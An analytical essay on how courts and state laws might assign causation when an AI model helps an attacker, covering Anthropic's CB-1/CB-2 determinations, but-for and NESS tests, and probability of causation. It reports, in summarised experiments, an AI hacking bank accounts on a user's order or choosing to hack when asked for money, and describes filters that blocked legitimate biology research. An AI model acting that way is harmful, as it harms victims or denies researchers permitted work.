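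The scenario covers much less than the state laws do. The attack in the running example is large enough to fall under the laws, but Righetti's model excludes it because it is not an epidemic. The model also excludes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Righetti acknowledges that other threats need separate analysis, and suggests that his figures are better read as a lower bound on the total biological risk. A developer that used only this model to meet its assessment duty would miss most of the kinds of attack the laws cover.

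### What Anthropic concluded about its 2026 models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them with catastrophic results. The attacker in the running example has this background. A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

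In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, for the public and with extra safeguards, and as Mythos 5, for vetted partners. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, though it acknowledged that it was hard to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold. The model scored 0.56 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.221, but the laboratory trial shows why such a score is poor evidence of what a novice could do with the model's help. Anthropic also considered expert reviews and the model's general strength, and said it would assign CB-1 "by default" unless there was compelling evidence to the contrary. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons.

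The CB-2 decision was harder. The strongest evidence for crossing the threshold came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, designed a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists did better than all three teams with plant disease specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. But every team had the model, so the comparison with work done without AI depends on the graders' estimate, and six teams is a very small sample.

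However, the model rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models. Anthropic also thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

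That phrase is close to the wording of the state laws. Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, and a model could easily fall short of that while still giving the expert-level assistance that the laws describe. A finding that a model is below CB-2 therefore does not show that it would make no material contribution. How a court might use such statements is a separate question.

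Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reaches the same two conclusions. Anthropic found that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. But three weeks earlier Anthropic had said it held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and some of that uncertainty carries over to Opus 5.5 through the comparison.

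MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger human trials and conduct independent risk assessments with outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Outside tests help, but a company that commissions them and then makes the final judgment is still doing the risk assessment itself.

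### Why "cannot rule out" is enough

Anthropic has used this kind of reasoning since at least 2025. According to a summary of its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 provided the level of uplift that its policy treated as dangerous, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. This precautionary finding means that the evidence is not good enough to dismiss the danger. A developer can make this finding while thinking that the model is probably harmless.

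The argument for acting on so little evidence rests on the size of the possible loss. On Righetti's central estimates, a model that passed both of his tests would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion. If a developer thinks its model has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the expected loss is 1,200 deaths, or $10 billion, a year. Safeguards that prevented half of that loss would be worth $5 billion a year, which is probably far more than they would cost.

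The same arithmetic shows why "cannot rule out" needs a limit. No test can show that a risk is zero, but at a probability of 0.1 per cent, safeguards that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year and might well cost legitimate users more than that. The calculation also assumes that a blocked attacker has no other source of help. If an equally capable open-weight model is available, safeguards on the hosted model will prevent fewer deaths.

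Another drawback of a precautionary finding is that a developer can reach it by testing too little as well as by discovering real danger, and may then see no reason to learn more. Anthropic states that once it has put the necessary safeguards in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is sensible for deciding about release, but it leaves less evidence about how much the model helps people, which the families in the running example would need.

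### The cost of false alarms

Safeguards also stop people who mean no harm. When the filters on Fable 5 detected certain biology topics, they passed the user's question to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85 per cent in August but continued to bar work with both good and harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology.

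Almost everyone a filter stops will be innocent, however good the filter is. At Righetti's baseline rate of 0.03 per million, fewer than one of the world's 20 million science graduates with the means to attempt such an attack would do so in a given year. Other kinds of misuse are more common, but a developer still cannot judge a filter by the share of blocked users who turn out to be dangerous. A better measure is how much harm each false alarm does. Someone who gets an answer from a slightly weaker model loses little, but a vaccine researcher who cannot use the best model for months may lose a lot, as may the patients waiting for the vaccine.

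Missed risks still deserve more weight than false alarms, because a developer can correct a false alarm by relaxing its filters, as Anthropic did after about two months, but cannot undo an epidemic. This is a stronger reason for strict safeguards at launch than for keeping them strict. As evidence about real users accumulates, a developer should be able to narrow its filters, provided it also checks whether dangerous requests are getting through more often, which the 85 per cent reduction alone does not show.

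Developers can reduce the conflict by checking who is asking as well as what they ask. Organisations can apply for verified access if the safeguards on Opus 5.5 impede their biological research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). This should help an established laboratory more than a student working alone, who may have no organisation to apply through.

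## Whether the attack would have happened without the model

A court deciding the families' negligence claim must compare the attack with what would have happened if the developer had taken proper care. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2021) explained this but-for test in *Doull v. Foster*, a case about a nurse practitioner who failed to diagnose a blood clot in a patient's lung. The jury found that she had been negligent but that her negligence had not harmed the patient. It apparently believed an expert who said that an earlier diagnosis would have made no difference.

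A harm can have any number of but-for causes, so the families don't have to show that the hosted model was the only cause of the attack, or even the main one.

### What the court imagines away

Suppose the court asks what would have happened without the one answer that solved a problem the attacker was stuck on. The attack would probably still have gone ahead, because the attacker could have asked the hosted model again in different words. Without the hosted model, the attacker would still have had the published papers and the open-weight model, and the result depends on how good those were. Without any AI model, the attacker would have had only the papers, and it is most plausible that the attack would have failed.

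Negligence law narrows the range of hypotheticals a court should compare with what happened. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, describe it as a fundamental requirement that the wrongful aspect of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. Offering a chatbot to the public is not wrongful in itself. If the breach was a lack of safeguards, the court should imagine the same hosted model with the safeguards a careful developer would have used. If the breach was a failure to test, the court has to ask what the test would have found and how the developer would have responded. The model may therefore have made the attack possible even though the breach made no difference, if the attacker would have got past reasonable safeguards too.

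The state reporting laws call for a different comparison. The test under California's SB 53 is what a developer's handling of its model contributed to the attack, whether or not the developer was careless, so the natural comparison is with a world where the developer never released the model. An attack could therefore be reportable even if the families cannot prove that negligence caused it.

### The replaceability defence

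The developer's best answer to the families is that the attacker did not need its model:

1. The attacker could have got equally good help from another source.
2. The attacker would have used that source, and the attack would have succeeded.
3. The hosted model was therefore not a but-for cause of the deaths.

OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT gave the Florida gunman only public information is a version of the first premise. But a paper can contain the fact an attacker needs and still be a poor substitute for a chatbot, because the attacker has to find the paper, recognise the relevant passage and adapt it to their circumstances. Advice the attacker did not ask for is even harder to replace, because people cannot search for an idea that has not occurred to them. The open-weight model is a more serious alternative because it too can tailor its answers. But if it gives wrong answers to the questions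 the hosted model answered correctly, the first premise is false for the open-weight model.

The second premise needs separate evidence, because showing that the attacker could have carried out the attack without the hosted model does not show that they would have. The attacker had the open-weight model but kept returning to the hosted one for four months, perhaps because it gave better answers or perhaps only because it was more convenient. Even convenience can matter, since Righetti estimates that most people would give up such a project within months. But this attacker persisted for four months, which suggests that a little extra difficulty would not have stopped them.

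The defence also depends on several things all being true. Suppose a jury thinks it 80 per cent likely that equal help was available, 70 per cent likely that the attacker would then have used it and carried on, and 80 per cent likely that the resulting attack would have worked. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is about 45 per cent (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8). If there was no other route to the attack, the chance that it would not have happened is about 55 per cent, so the families have proved but-for causation.

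The families bear the burden of proof, however, so the developer wins if the evidence is evenly balanced on what the attacker would have done without the model.

The defence is troubling when several developers offer similar models. Suppose three hosted models are equally capable and equally poorly safeguarded, and the attacker uses one of them. Its developer can argue that the attacker could have used either of the other two. Each of the other developers could have argued the same if its model had been used, so the families would lose in every case, even though all three developers were careless.

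In Wright's *Blaming the Scots for the common law's factual causation follies* (2011), an email discussion among lawyers, Sandy Steel says that a claimant in English law must ordinarily prove either that the breach left them worse off or that the loss would otherwise have come about through another tort. Under that rule, a careless developer could not escape liability by arguing that the attacker would otherwise have used an equally careless rival's model. It could still argue that the attacker would have used the published papers, or an open-weight model whose developer had taken reasonable care.

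The defence is most persuasive as an argument about compensation. Suppose the attacker had already saved the correct answer from the open-weight model, whose developer had not been careless, and asked the hosted model only to confirm it. The court would not need to speculate about where else the attacker might have looked. The same people would have died on the same day without the hosted model, so its developer left them no worse off. Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* treats this limit separately from causation. Damages are supposed to put right what a wrong has changed, so the defence should probably succeed on these facts. It is much weaker when the alternative is a rival model that the attacker never opened.

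### Tests for causes that duplicate each other

Courts have long known that the but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. The standard example is two carelessly tended campfires that spread, merge and burn down a hunting lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed the lodge, so neither is a but-for cause, and the test, applied strictly, would leave neither camper liable.

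The example comes from the Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of US law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow. Section 26 adopts the but-for test as the general rule. Section 27 makes an exception for multiple sufficient causes and treats each fire as a factual cause. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted this exception in *Doull*, but told judges to instruct juries that each cause must have been operating when the harm occurred. A rival model that the attacker never opened played no part in the attack, so section 27 would not help the families against that version of the defence. It could help them if both models gave the attacker the same answer.

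No chatbot answer is sufficient for an attack, because someone must still obtain materials and act. The Restatement's commentary addresses this with "causal sets", groups of conditions that were each necessary for the harm. Under the commentary, such sets can compete. The families could argue that the attacker's own efforts formed one set with the hosted model's answer and another with the open-weight model's.

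Under the first two Restatements, the test was instead whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. They still required but-for causation except where there were multiple sufficient causes, but the wording obscured this. The Massachusetts court thought the phrase could be too strict, because it may exclude a small cause that was still necessary, and too lenient, because it may lead jurors to punish serious negligence without asking whether it made any difference. Jurors could make the second mistake in the running example, because four months of conversations about a weapon would look substantial to almost anyone.

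The court therefore abandoned the phrase for most negligence cases but kept it for asbestos and other toxic exposures, where it can be impossible to tell which exposures were necessary. The families might compare the attacker's sources of knowledge to such exposures. That comparison would be more convincing if the attacker had destroyed all their notes than if surviving records showed which answers they followed.

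Richard Wright's NESS test goes further than either Restatement approach, defining a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces it to a 1985 article in which Wright built on work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré and by J.L. Mackie. To apply it, the court starts with actual conditions, such as the attacker's intention, training, equipment and materials. It adds the hosted model's answer and leaves out the open-weight model's. If this set was enough for the attack, but would not have been without the hosted model's answer, that answer was a cause.

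A rival model that the attacker never consulted does not affect this reasoning, because the NESS test concerns what happened rather than what might have happened instead. Under NESS, the developer therefore cannot use the replaceability defence to deny causation, but can still argue that the victims were no worse off.

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call Wright's work the most successful and influential in the area in recent years. It is still awkward to apply here, because Wright understands causation in terms of laws of nature, and no known law determines whether a person who gets a given answer from a model will carry out an attack. The breach may also be an omission. Suppose that two models both lacked safeguards and the attacker needed only one of them. Adding safeguards to just one model would not have prevented the attack. Wright (2001) treats such overdetermined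 omissions separately.

### The English rule and the American statutes

The statutory phrase "materially contribute" resembles Lord Reid's wording in the House of Lords case *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956). John Wardlaw worked in a foundry for eight years and developed a lung disease from silica dust. Some of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and his employer had no known way to control it. The rest came from grinders whose extraction equipment the employer had allowed to clog, in breach of safety regulations. Lord Reid said that Wardlaw had to prove that the breach "caused or materially contributed to his injury". Wardlaw won full damages of £2,000, even though most of the dust probably came from the hammers.

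The House of Lords later explained in *McGhee v National Coal Board* that the dust from the grinders was not enough to cause the disease by itself and did not have to be. Lawyers still disagree about whether *Bonnington* is an exception to the but-for test. Foster (2022), in *Material Contribution in Bonnington*, argues that it is not. Bailey (2018), in *‘Material contribution’ after Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board*, agrees, citing Wardlaw's medical history. X-rays in 1948 and 1949 showed no disease, but he had it by May 1950. Bailey infers that the combined dust had only just become enough to cause the disease, so Wardlaw would not have fallen ill when he did without the dust from the grinders.

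The English Court of Appeal took the opposite view in *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), holding that the rule also covers indivisible injuries, such as death, which cannot be split into parts with separate causes. According to Crown Office Chambers' *The material contribution test and indivisible injury* (2023), a defendant who materially contributed to such an injury can be liable for all of it, even if it might have happened without the breach. The claimant must first prove general causation.

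The claimant in *Holmes* had Parkinson's disease after working with a toxic solvent, and he lost because he could not prove causation. One judge imagined a person who falls ill after losing 70 of 100 units of brain cells. If the solvent destroyed 35 of those units, a court could easily find that it materially contributed to the illness, but this would be less obvious if it destroyed only one. Such counting works badly for knowledge, because one answer out of 70 may be the one the attacker could not do without.

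*A Source of Material Confusion* (2025), a case note in the Cambridge Law Journal, criticises *Holmes* for blurring the line between contributing to a harm and increasing its risk. It also notes that the court left overdetermined causes for a later case. The English rule therefore does not yet settle cases in which two models give an attacker the same answer.

The table shows whether the hosted model would count as a factual cause under each test, assuming the other model would have been enough for the attack to succeed.

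| Test | The attacker never opened the other model, but would have | Both models gave the attacker the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| But-for (Third Restatement, section 26) | No | No |
| Multiple sufficient causes (section 27) | No | Yes |
| "Substantial factor" as the first two Restatements defined it | No | Possibly |
| NESS | Yes | Yes |
| *Bonnington*, as *Holmes* interprets it | Unsettled | Unsettled |

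The US state laws don't define the causal test, so a court would probably start from but-for causation, which the Massachusetts court found to be the usual requirement in more than two-thirds of US jurisdictions. California's legislative history also supports this, because the Assembly committee linked the definition to marginal risk, which compares the risk with the model to the risk without it.

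SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information suggests a looser test. It gives developers a limited defence that the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere, but legislators left rival models out of it. If "materially contribute" already excluded any model that the attacker could and would have replaced, developers could use rival models as a defence anyway. The better reading is probably that a model can materially contribute through help the attacker actually used, even if a rival would have provided the same help. This reading is closer to the NESS test than to the but-for test, but the text does not require it.

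### Three hard cases

**The model only saves time.** In the earlier case, the hosted model saved the attacker two weeks. If the target was a railway station, a later attack would have killed mostly different people, so most of the 120 families could show that their relatives would have survived it. If the target was a workplace with the same staff every day, the developer could reply that its model shortened the victims' lives by only two weeks. That would still be a harm, but the damages could be very small.

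It seems odd that the developer's liability should depend on who uses the building. A court might therefore treat the change of date as a coincidence and reject the station claims for lack of legal cause. That would be too generous to the developer if the extra two weeks would also have given the police a real chance to intervene, or the attacker time to give up. The date matters less for a reporting duty, which does not depend on who died.

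**The model only raises the death toll.** Suppose the attack would have killed 40 people without the model and killed 120 with it. The model caused 80 deaths, but perhaps nobody can tell which 80. If every victim was equally exposed, each had a 67 per cent chance (80 out of 120) of surviving without the model. All 120 families might then win, and the developer would pay for 40 deaths it did not cause. If 70 people would have died anyway, the chance falls to 42 per cent and every family might lose, although the model caused 50 deaths.

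English courts sometimes avoid such extremes by dividing the damages. Bailey describes a case in which an employer was responsible for about half of a worker's exposure to asbestos. The court upheld a 25 per cent reduction in damages and said it would have accepted 50 per cent. It could divide the damages because asbestosis gets worse with exposure. A court might do the same for a survivor whose injuries the model made worse, but not for a death, which has no degrees of severity.

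The choice of test also affects whether the developer must report the attack. Suppose 90 people would have died without the model and 120 died with it. Under a but-for test, the model added 30 deaths, which is below California's threshold of more than 50. If contributing to the attack as a whole is enough, all 120 deaths count and the developer must report it.

**The model only translates jargon.** An attacker might find the right paper but not understand it until a model explains it in plain language. People debated this case in 2024 under a LessWrong forum post about SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. In *My takes on SB 1047*, leogao (2024) took "materially contribute" to mean that the harm would not have happened without the model. On this reading, halving the cost of a biological weapon probably would not count, because a determined terrorist would pay double, but cutting it a hundredfold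 probably would, as would giving advice that human experts refuse to give on moral grounds.

leogao had checked this with a law professor whom one of the bill's sponsors recommended, but did not claim to be giving legal advice. The figures are useful as illustrations, though cost is an imperfect measure of determination. Twice the cost may be trivial for a wealthy group and prohibitive for someone working alone.

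The bill excluded information that was reasonably accessible to an ordinary person. A commenter on *My takes on SB 1047* argued that a paper full of jargon might not be reasonably accessible, so a model that explained it could be making a material contribution. But the explanation probably would not count as one if the attacker could easily and affordably have hired an unscrupulous expert. Another commenter objected that the law would not punish a popular science YouTuber for an equally clear explanation. A third replied that a chatbot is more like a private tutor, and that people would hold a tutor responsible for knowingly coaching a pupil through making and releasing a weapon.

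The comparison with a tutor fits a long conversation about a particular plan better than a single explanation of a term. SB 53 no longer refers to an ordinary person, and its exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form". An explanation that a beginner can follow is arguably not similar in form to a specialist paper, even if it contains the same facts. The hosted model's developer could therefore lose the exclusion by making difficult material easy to understand. In a negligence claim, however, the question is whether this attacker needed the explanation. With a biology degree, they may well have managed without it, while a complete beginner might not have.

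### How lay people judge an AI system's part in misuse

In a US civil trial, these questions usually go to a jury. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on how lay people approach them, one with 50 participants and four with about 160 each. Participants in the UK and the US read short stories about bank account hacks involving an AI system. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without that party's contribution.

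In the misuse version, a user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it did so. On average, participants rated the user higher than the AI for both causality (82 to 62) and blame (87 to 47). But their but-for judgments were almost the same for both. On average, they put the likelihood of the loss at 24 without the user and 22 without the AI. This supports the Massachusetts court's worry that jurors who hear only a general word such as "substantial" may not apply the but-for test.

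Another experiment reversed the roles, so that the AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did it. This is closer to a weapons case in that a human carries out the crime. Participants rated the person about 84 for causality and the AI 56. In both versions, they saw the human as the main cause but still thought the AI played a part.

A further experiment added the developer, which had found in testing that its AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated the developer at roughly 80 for causality, not significantly below the malicious user, and the AI at about 54. They blamed the user more but thought the developer was better placed to foresee the harm. In another version, the user asked only for money, the AI chose to hack, and the developer had skipped the tests. The developer's ratings for causality and blame did not differ significantly.

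These results should worry a developer that hopes jurors will see the attacker as the only real cause, but they are weaker evidence about the families' case. The AI in the stories usually carried out the hacking itself instead of giving advice. Participants did not hear a judge's instructions or discuss their answers with each other, as jurors would. The stories also made each party's role clear, whereas the parties at a trial would dispute who did what.

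The experiments did not test the replaceability defence, because the stories offered the user no other source of help. But Carro and Lagnado cite earlier research in which people held each party less responsible when several parties had each done enough to produce the result. Jurors might therefore blame a developer less if it shows them the published papers and the open-weight model's output, even under a legal test that treats its model as a cause.

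## From average uplift to proof in a single case

The families could call an expert to tell the jury how much the hosted model helped people in uplift trials. But these trials measure a model's effect on a group, and the families have to prove its effect on one attacker. People who say a drug or chemical injured them have long faced the same difficulty, and US courts have developed a rule for it.

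### General and specific causation

*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a handbook for federal judges, distinguishes general causation (whether an agent can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it caused a particular person's disease). Lawyers did not widely draw this distinction until later in the 1990s, according to *The First Daubert Motion* (2026).

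The best-known case on the subject concerned Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that about 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States took between 1957 and 1982. Two children with limb defects sued the manufacturer, but most of their experts would say only that Bendectin was "capable of causing" such defects. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Kozinski, 1995), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this was not enough because the children had to prove that the drug had caused their own defects. One expert said it had, but the court excluded his evidence because he could not explain how he had ruled out other causes.

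General causation should be the easier part for the families in the running example to prove. A trial showing that the hosted model raised biology graduates' success rate would be good evidence that the model can help such people. But some graduates would succeed without it, just as some children whose mothers never took Bendectin are born with limb defects.

"Signature" diseases, which do not occur without exposure to a particular agent, are an exception. *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual* (2026) reports that the handbook's latest edition keeps this exception. If a claimant has such a disease, proof of general causation is nearly enough to establish specific causation. A weapons attack would be comparable only if nobody could carry it out without AI, but people made chemical and biological weapons long before chatbots existed.

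### Why doubling the risk matters

Suppose 1,000 people attempt the same attack with the model's help and 30 succeed. Another 1,000 similar people attempt it without the model and 10 succeed. If the model never causes someone to fail who would have succeeded without it, 10 of the 30 would have succeeded anyway and the other 20 succeeded because of the model. For an attacker drawn at random from the 30, the chance that the model made the difference is 20 in 30, or about 67 per cent.

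In general, let *p₁* be the success rate with the model and *p₀* the rate without it. The risk ratio, RR, is *p₁*/*p₀*, and

probability of causation = (*p₁* − *p₀*)/*p₁* = 1 − 1/RR.

At a ratio of 2, the probability of causation is exactly 50 per cent, so any higher ratio makes it more likely than not. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule to Bendectin. About one child in 1,000 is born with a limb reduction defect, so the claimants had to show a rate above two in 1,000 among children whose mothers took the drug. None of their experts on population statistics claimed that the rate was that high.

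The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that the people with and without the model do not differ in other ways that affect their success. If skilled people were more likely to use the model, the group with the model would do better even if the model were useless. Random assignment guards against this, which gives AI trials an advantage over most evidence about toxic substances. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that exposing people to a suspected poison as an experiment would be unethical, so researchers usually have to observe people whose exposure they did not control.

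The formula also assumes that the model never prevents a success. This is doubtful, because bad advice, such as the incorrect DNA sequences in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, could cause someone to fail who would have succeeded without the model.

### The probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the quantity that a court wants without making either assumption. The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. If *X* means that the attacker used the model and *Y* that the attack succeeded,

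PN = P(*Y* would have been false without *X* | *X* and *Y* are both true).

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what data can reveal about PN. If there is no confounding, it must lie within these bounds:

max(0, *p₁* − *p₀*)/*p₁* ≤ PN ≤ min(*p₁*, 1 − *p₀*)/*p₁*.

When the model raises the success rate, the lower bound on PN is 1 − 1/RR. The upper bound is 100 per cent unless *p₁* and *p₀* add up to more than 1. With success rates of 3 and 1 per cent, PN is therefore between 67 and 100 per cent. Among 1,000 people, it would be 100 per cent if the model misled all 10 who would have succeeded alone and enabled 30 others. A trial cannot exclude this, because nobody attempts the task both with the model and without it. When success is rare, enough people fail with the model to include everyone it could have misled, so the upper bound is not useful.

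Kozinski wrote that a relative risk below two "actually tends to disprove legal causation". That is true only if the exposure never prevents the harm. Without that assumption, a relative risk of 1.2 is compatible with any probability of causation from 17 to 100 per cent. Claimants with no other evidence would still lose, because they bear the burden of proof, but the study would not have disproved causation. Tian and Pearl therefore call the threshold of two a conservative reading of the civil standard.

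Confounding can mislead a court less obviously, because the attacker chose to use the model and trial participants did not. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, so the simple formula gives a PN of 12.5 per cent. Outside the trial, where patients decide for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of 1,000 non-users. The two groups are the same size, so the non-users' deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 patients overall, which equals the trial's death rate without the drug. The non-users therefore account for all the deaths expected without the drug, so nobody who chose it would have died without it, and PN for the users who died is 100 per cent.

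Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived these numbers. A similar calculation for AI would need success rates for real attackers who chose to use a model and for those who did not, and attacks are too rare to estimate these rates. Still, if the people who turn to a chatbot are mainly those who cannot manage alone, which is plausible, a trial understates how often their successes depend on it.

More detailed data can narrow the bounds. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) narrows them using measured characteristics of the people studied, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of how the causes are connected. For this attacker, the natural comparison is between biology graduates with and without the model. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the model's effect differed for participants with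 more biology experience, but they could test this only on the cell-growing task, and nearly all their participants were novices.

The probability of necessity (PN) is a but-for test expressed as a probability. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) shows that it therefore has the same trouble with duplicate causes. If the open-weight model would certainly have supplied the same answer, PN for the hosted model is zero, even if the attacker relied on the hosted model throughout. A court that read "materially contribute" to include help the attacker actually used would need evidence other than a risk ratio.

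### What the laboratory trial implies

The formula converts Hong and colleagues' ratio of 1.4 for a typical task into a 29 per cent probability of causation. The ends of the ratio's interval, 0.74 and 2.62, give probabilities of 0 and 62 per cent (a ratio below 1 produces a negative number, which is treated as zero). On this evidence alone the families would lose, though the interval includes ratios high enough for them to win.

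The 29 per cent applies to a single laboratory task. An attack requires many, so the figure is not the probability that a model made the difference to an attack. If an attack consisted of five independent tasks and the model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the overall ratio would be about 5.4 and the probability of causation 81 per cent. But if anyone able to do the hardest task could do the others unaided, only the model's effect on the hardest task would count. If the model had no effect on that task, the overall ratio would be 1.

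The trial's results do not suggest that the benefit compounds. For completing all three core tasks, the same statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32, which implies 24 per cent. Completing those tasks still falls short of an attack, since participants worked on them separately and never carried out a whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a complete project from their results.

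An expert could also use the wrong kind of ratio. Hong and colleagues report odds ratios for progress through the steps of each task. These compare the odds of success and can be much larger than risk ratios. If a model raises the success rate from 50 to 67 per cent, it doubles the odds, from 1 to 2. Putting 2 into the formula would give 50 per cent, but the risk ratio is 1.33, which gives the correct answer of 25 per cent. The two ratios are nearly the same only when success is rare.

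Ratios of rubric scores are a worse guide to how much a model raises the chance of a successful attack. Suppose attack plans average 3 points out of 9 in a group working without a model and 6 in a group working with one. The score doubles, but the chance of success may not. If a plan needs 8 points to work, both groups might always fail, and if it needs 5, the model might account for every success. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Adding one point to every score would reduce it from 2 to 1.75, though the plans would be the same.

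### The more dangerous model can be harder to sue over

A court and a risk assessor could rank two models in opposite orders even if both knew the exact success rates. Suppose that people attempt an attack once every five years on average, and that it kills 10,000 people if it succeeds. Model A helps beginners, who almost always fail without it, while Model B helps trained teams, who fairly often succeed anyway.

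| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without the model | 1% | 20% |
| Success rate with the model | 3% | 24% |
| Expected extra deaths a year | 40 | 80 |
| Risk ratio | 3 | 1.2 |
| Probability of causation | 67% | 17% |

Model B is twice as dangerous, because it adds four percentage points to the success rate and Model A adds two. But only the families of Model A's victims could prove causation from these figures. The assessor subtracts the success rate without the model from the rate with it, while the court in effect divides the rate with the model by the rate without it. Model B's ratio is smaller because its baseline is higher. If the baselines were equal, the more dangerous model would also have the higher probability of causation.

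If both developers were careless and only causation is disputed, Model A's developer would pay too much and Model B's too little. Attacks with Model A's help would kill an expected 60 people a year, and its developer would pay for all 60 deaths although the model caused only 40 of them. Model B's developer would pay nothing for the 80 deaths its model caused. Kozinski acknowledged both kinds of injustice in a footnote and thought them inevitable when courts have to rely on probabilities. Courts could reduce them by awarding damages in proportion to the probability of causation, but he left any change in the standard to the states.

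The baseline can also change over time. If better open-weight models raised the success rate without Model A from 1 to 2 per cent, and the rate with it stayed at 3 per cent, the probability of causation would fall from 67 to 33 per cent. Model A would still cause 20 expected deaths a year, but its developer would be much harder to sue.

### Adding evidence about the attacker

Evidence about the particular attacker can greatly change the probability initially estimated from a trial result. The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A probability of 29 per cent is odds of about 0.4 (0.29/0.71). Suppose the attacker's notes show three weeks of failure at one step, then success the day after the hosted model answered a question about it. If jurors think such notes are five times as likely to exist when the model made the difference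 as when it did not, they should multiply the odds by five, which gives odds of about 2, or a probability of 67 per cent.

If the families start from 29 per cent, any evidence more than 2.5 times as likely if the model mattered as if it did not would take them past 50 per cent. The same notes would fall just short against Model B's developer, because they would raise the odds from 0.2 to exactly 1, a probability of 50 per cent, and the claimant must show more than that. Evidence can also help a developer. If Model A's user had written down the correct answer before asking the model, the probability could fall from 67 per cent to almost zero.

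The figure of five is the weak point because nobody has a collection of past attacks from which to estimate it, so a juror or an expert would have to judge it. It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. For example, a message thanking the model for solving the problem adds little to notes that already show the problem was solved that day.

The amount an attacker used a model is probably weaker evidence of the model's contribution than it looks. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how heavily participants with AI models used them and whether those participants succeeded at growing cells. Four months of conversations would show that the attacker kept trying, but a jury would need to know what the answers led to.

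Jurors should not treat these percentages as shares of a fixed total either. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses lung cancer rates of 0.67 per cent for workers exposed only to asbestos, 0.95 per cent for those who only smoked, and 4.51 per cent for those with both exposures. For a worker with both who develops cancer, the formula gives an 85 per cent chance that smoking was necessary and a 79 per cent chance that asbestos was. These add up to more than 100 per cent because many of the cancers would not have occurred without both exposures. An attacker might similarly have needed both AI models, in which case strong evidence against the open-weight model would not help the hosted model's developer.

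### Verdicts based on statistics alone

Suppose the families had no notes or conversations, only a trial of the hosted model with a ratio of 3. The probability would be 67 per cent, but many lawyers and philosophers would object to a verdict for the families based on that alone. Their usual example is a pedestrian hit by an unidentified bus in a town where one company runs 80 per cent of the buses. Most people are reluctant to make that company pay, although it is more likely than not that one of its buses hit the pedestrian.

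One explanation is that the market share figure would be the same whichever company's bus had hit the pedestrian, so it gives the court no information about this particular accident. A practical objection is that the large company would pay for every unidentified accident, including those its rivals caused, and the rivals would have less reason to drive carefully. Claimants might also stop looking for better evidence if the market share were enough to win.

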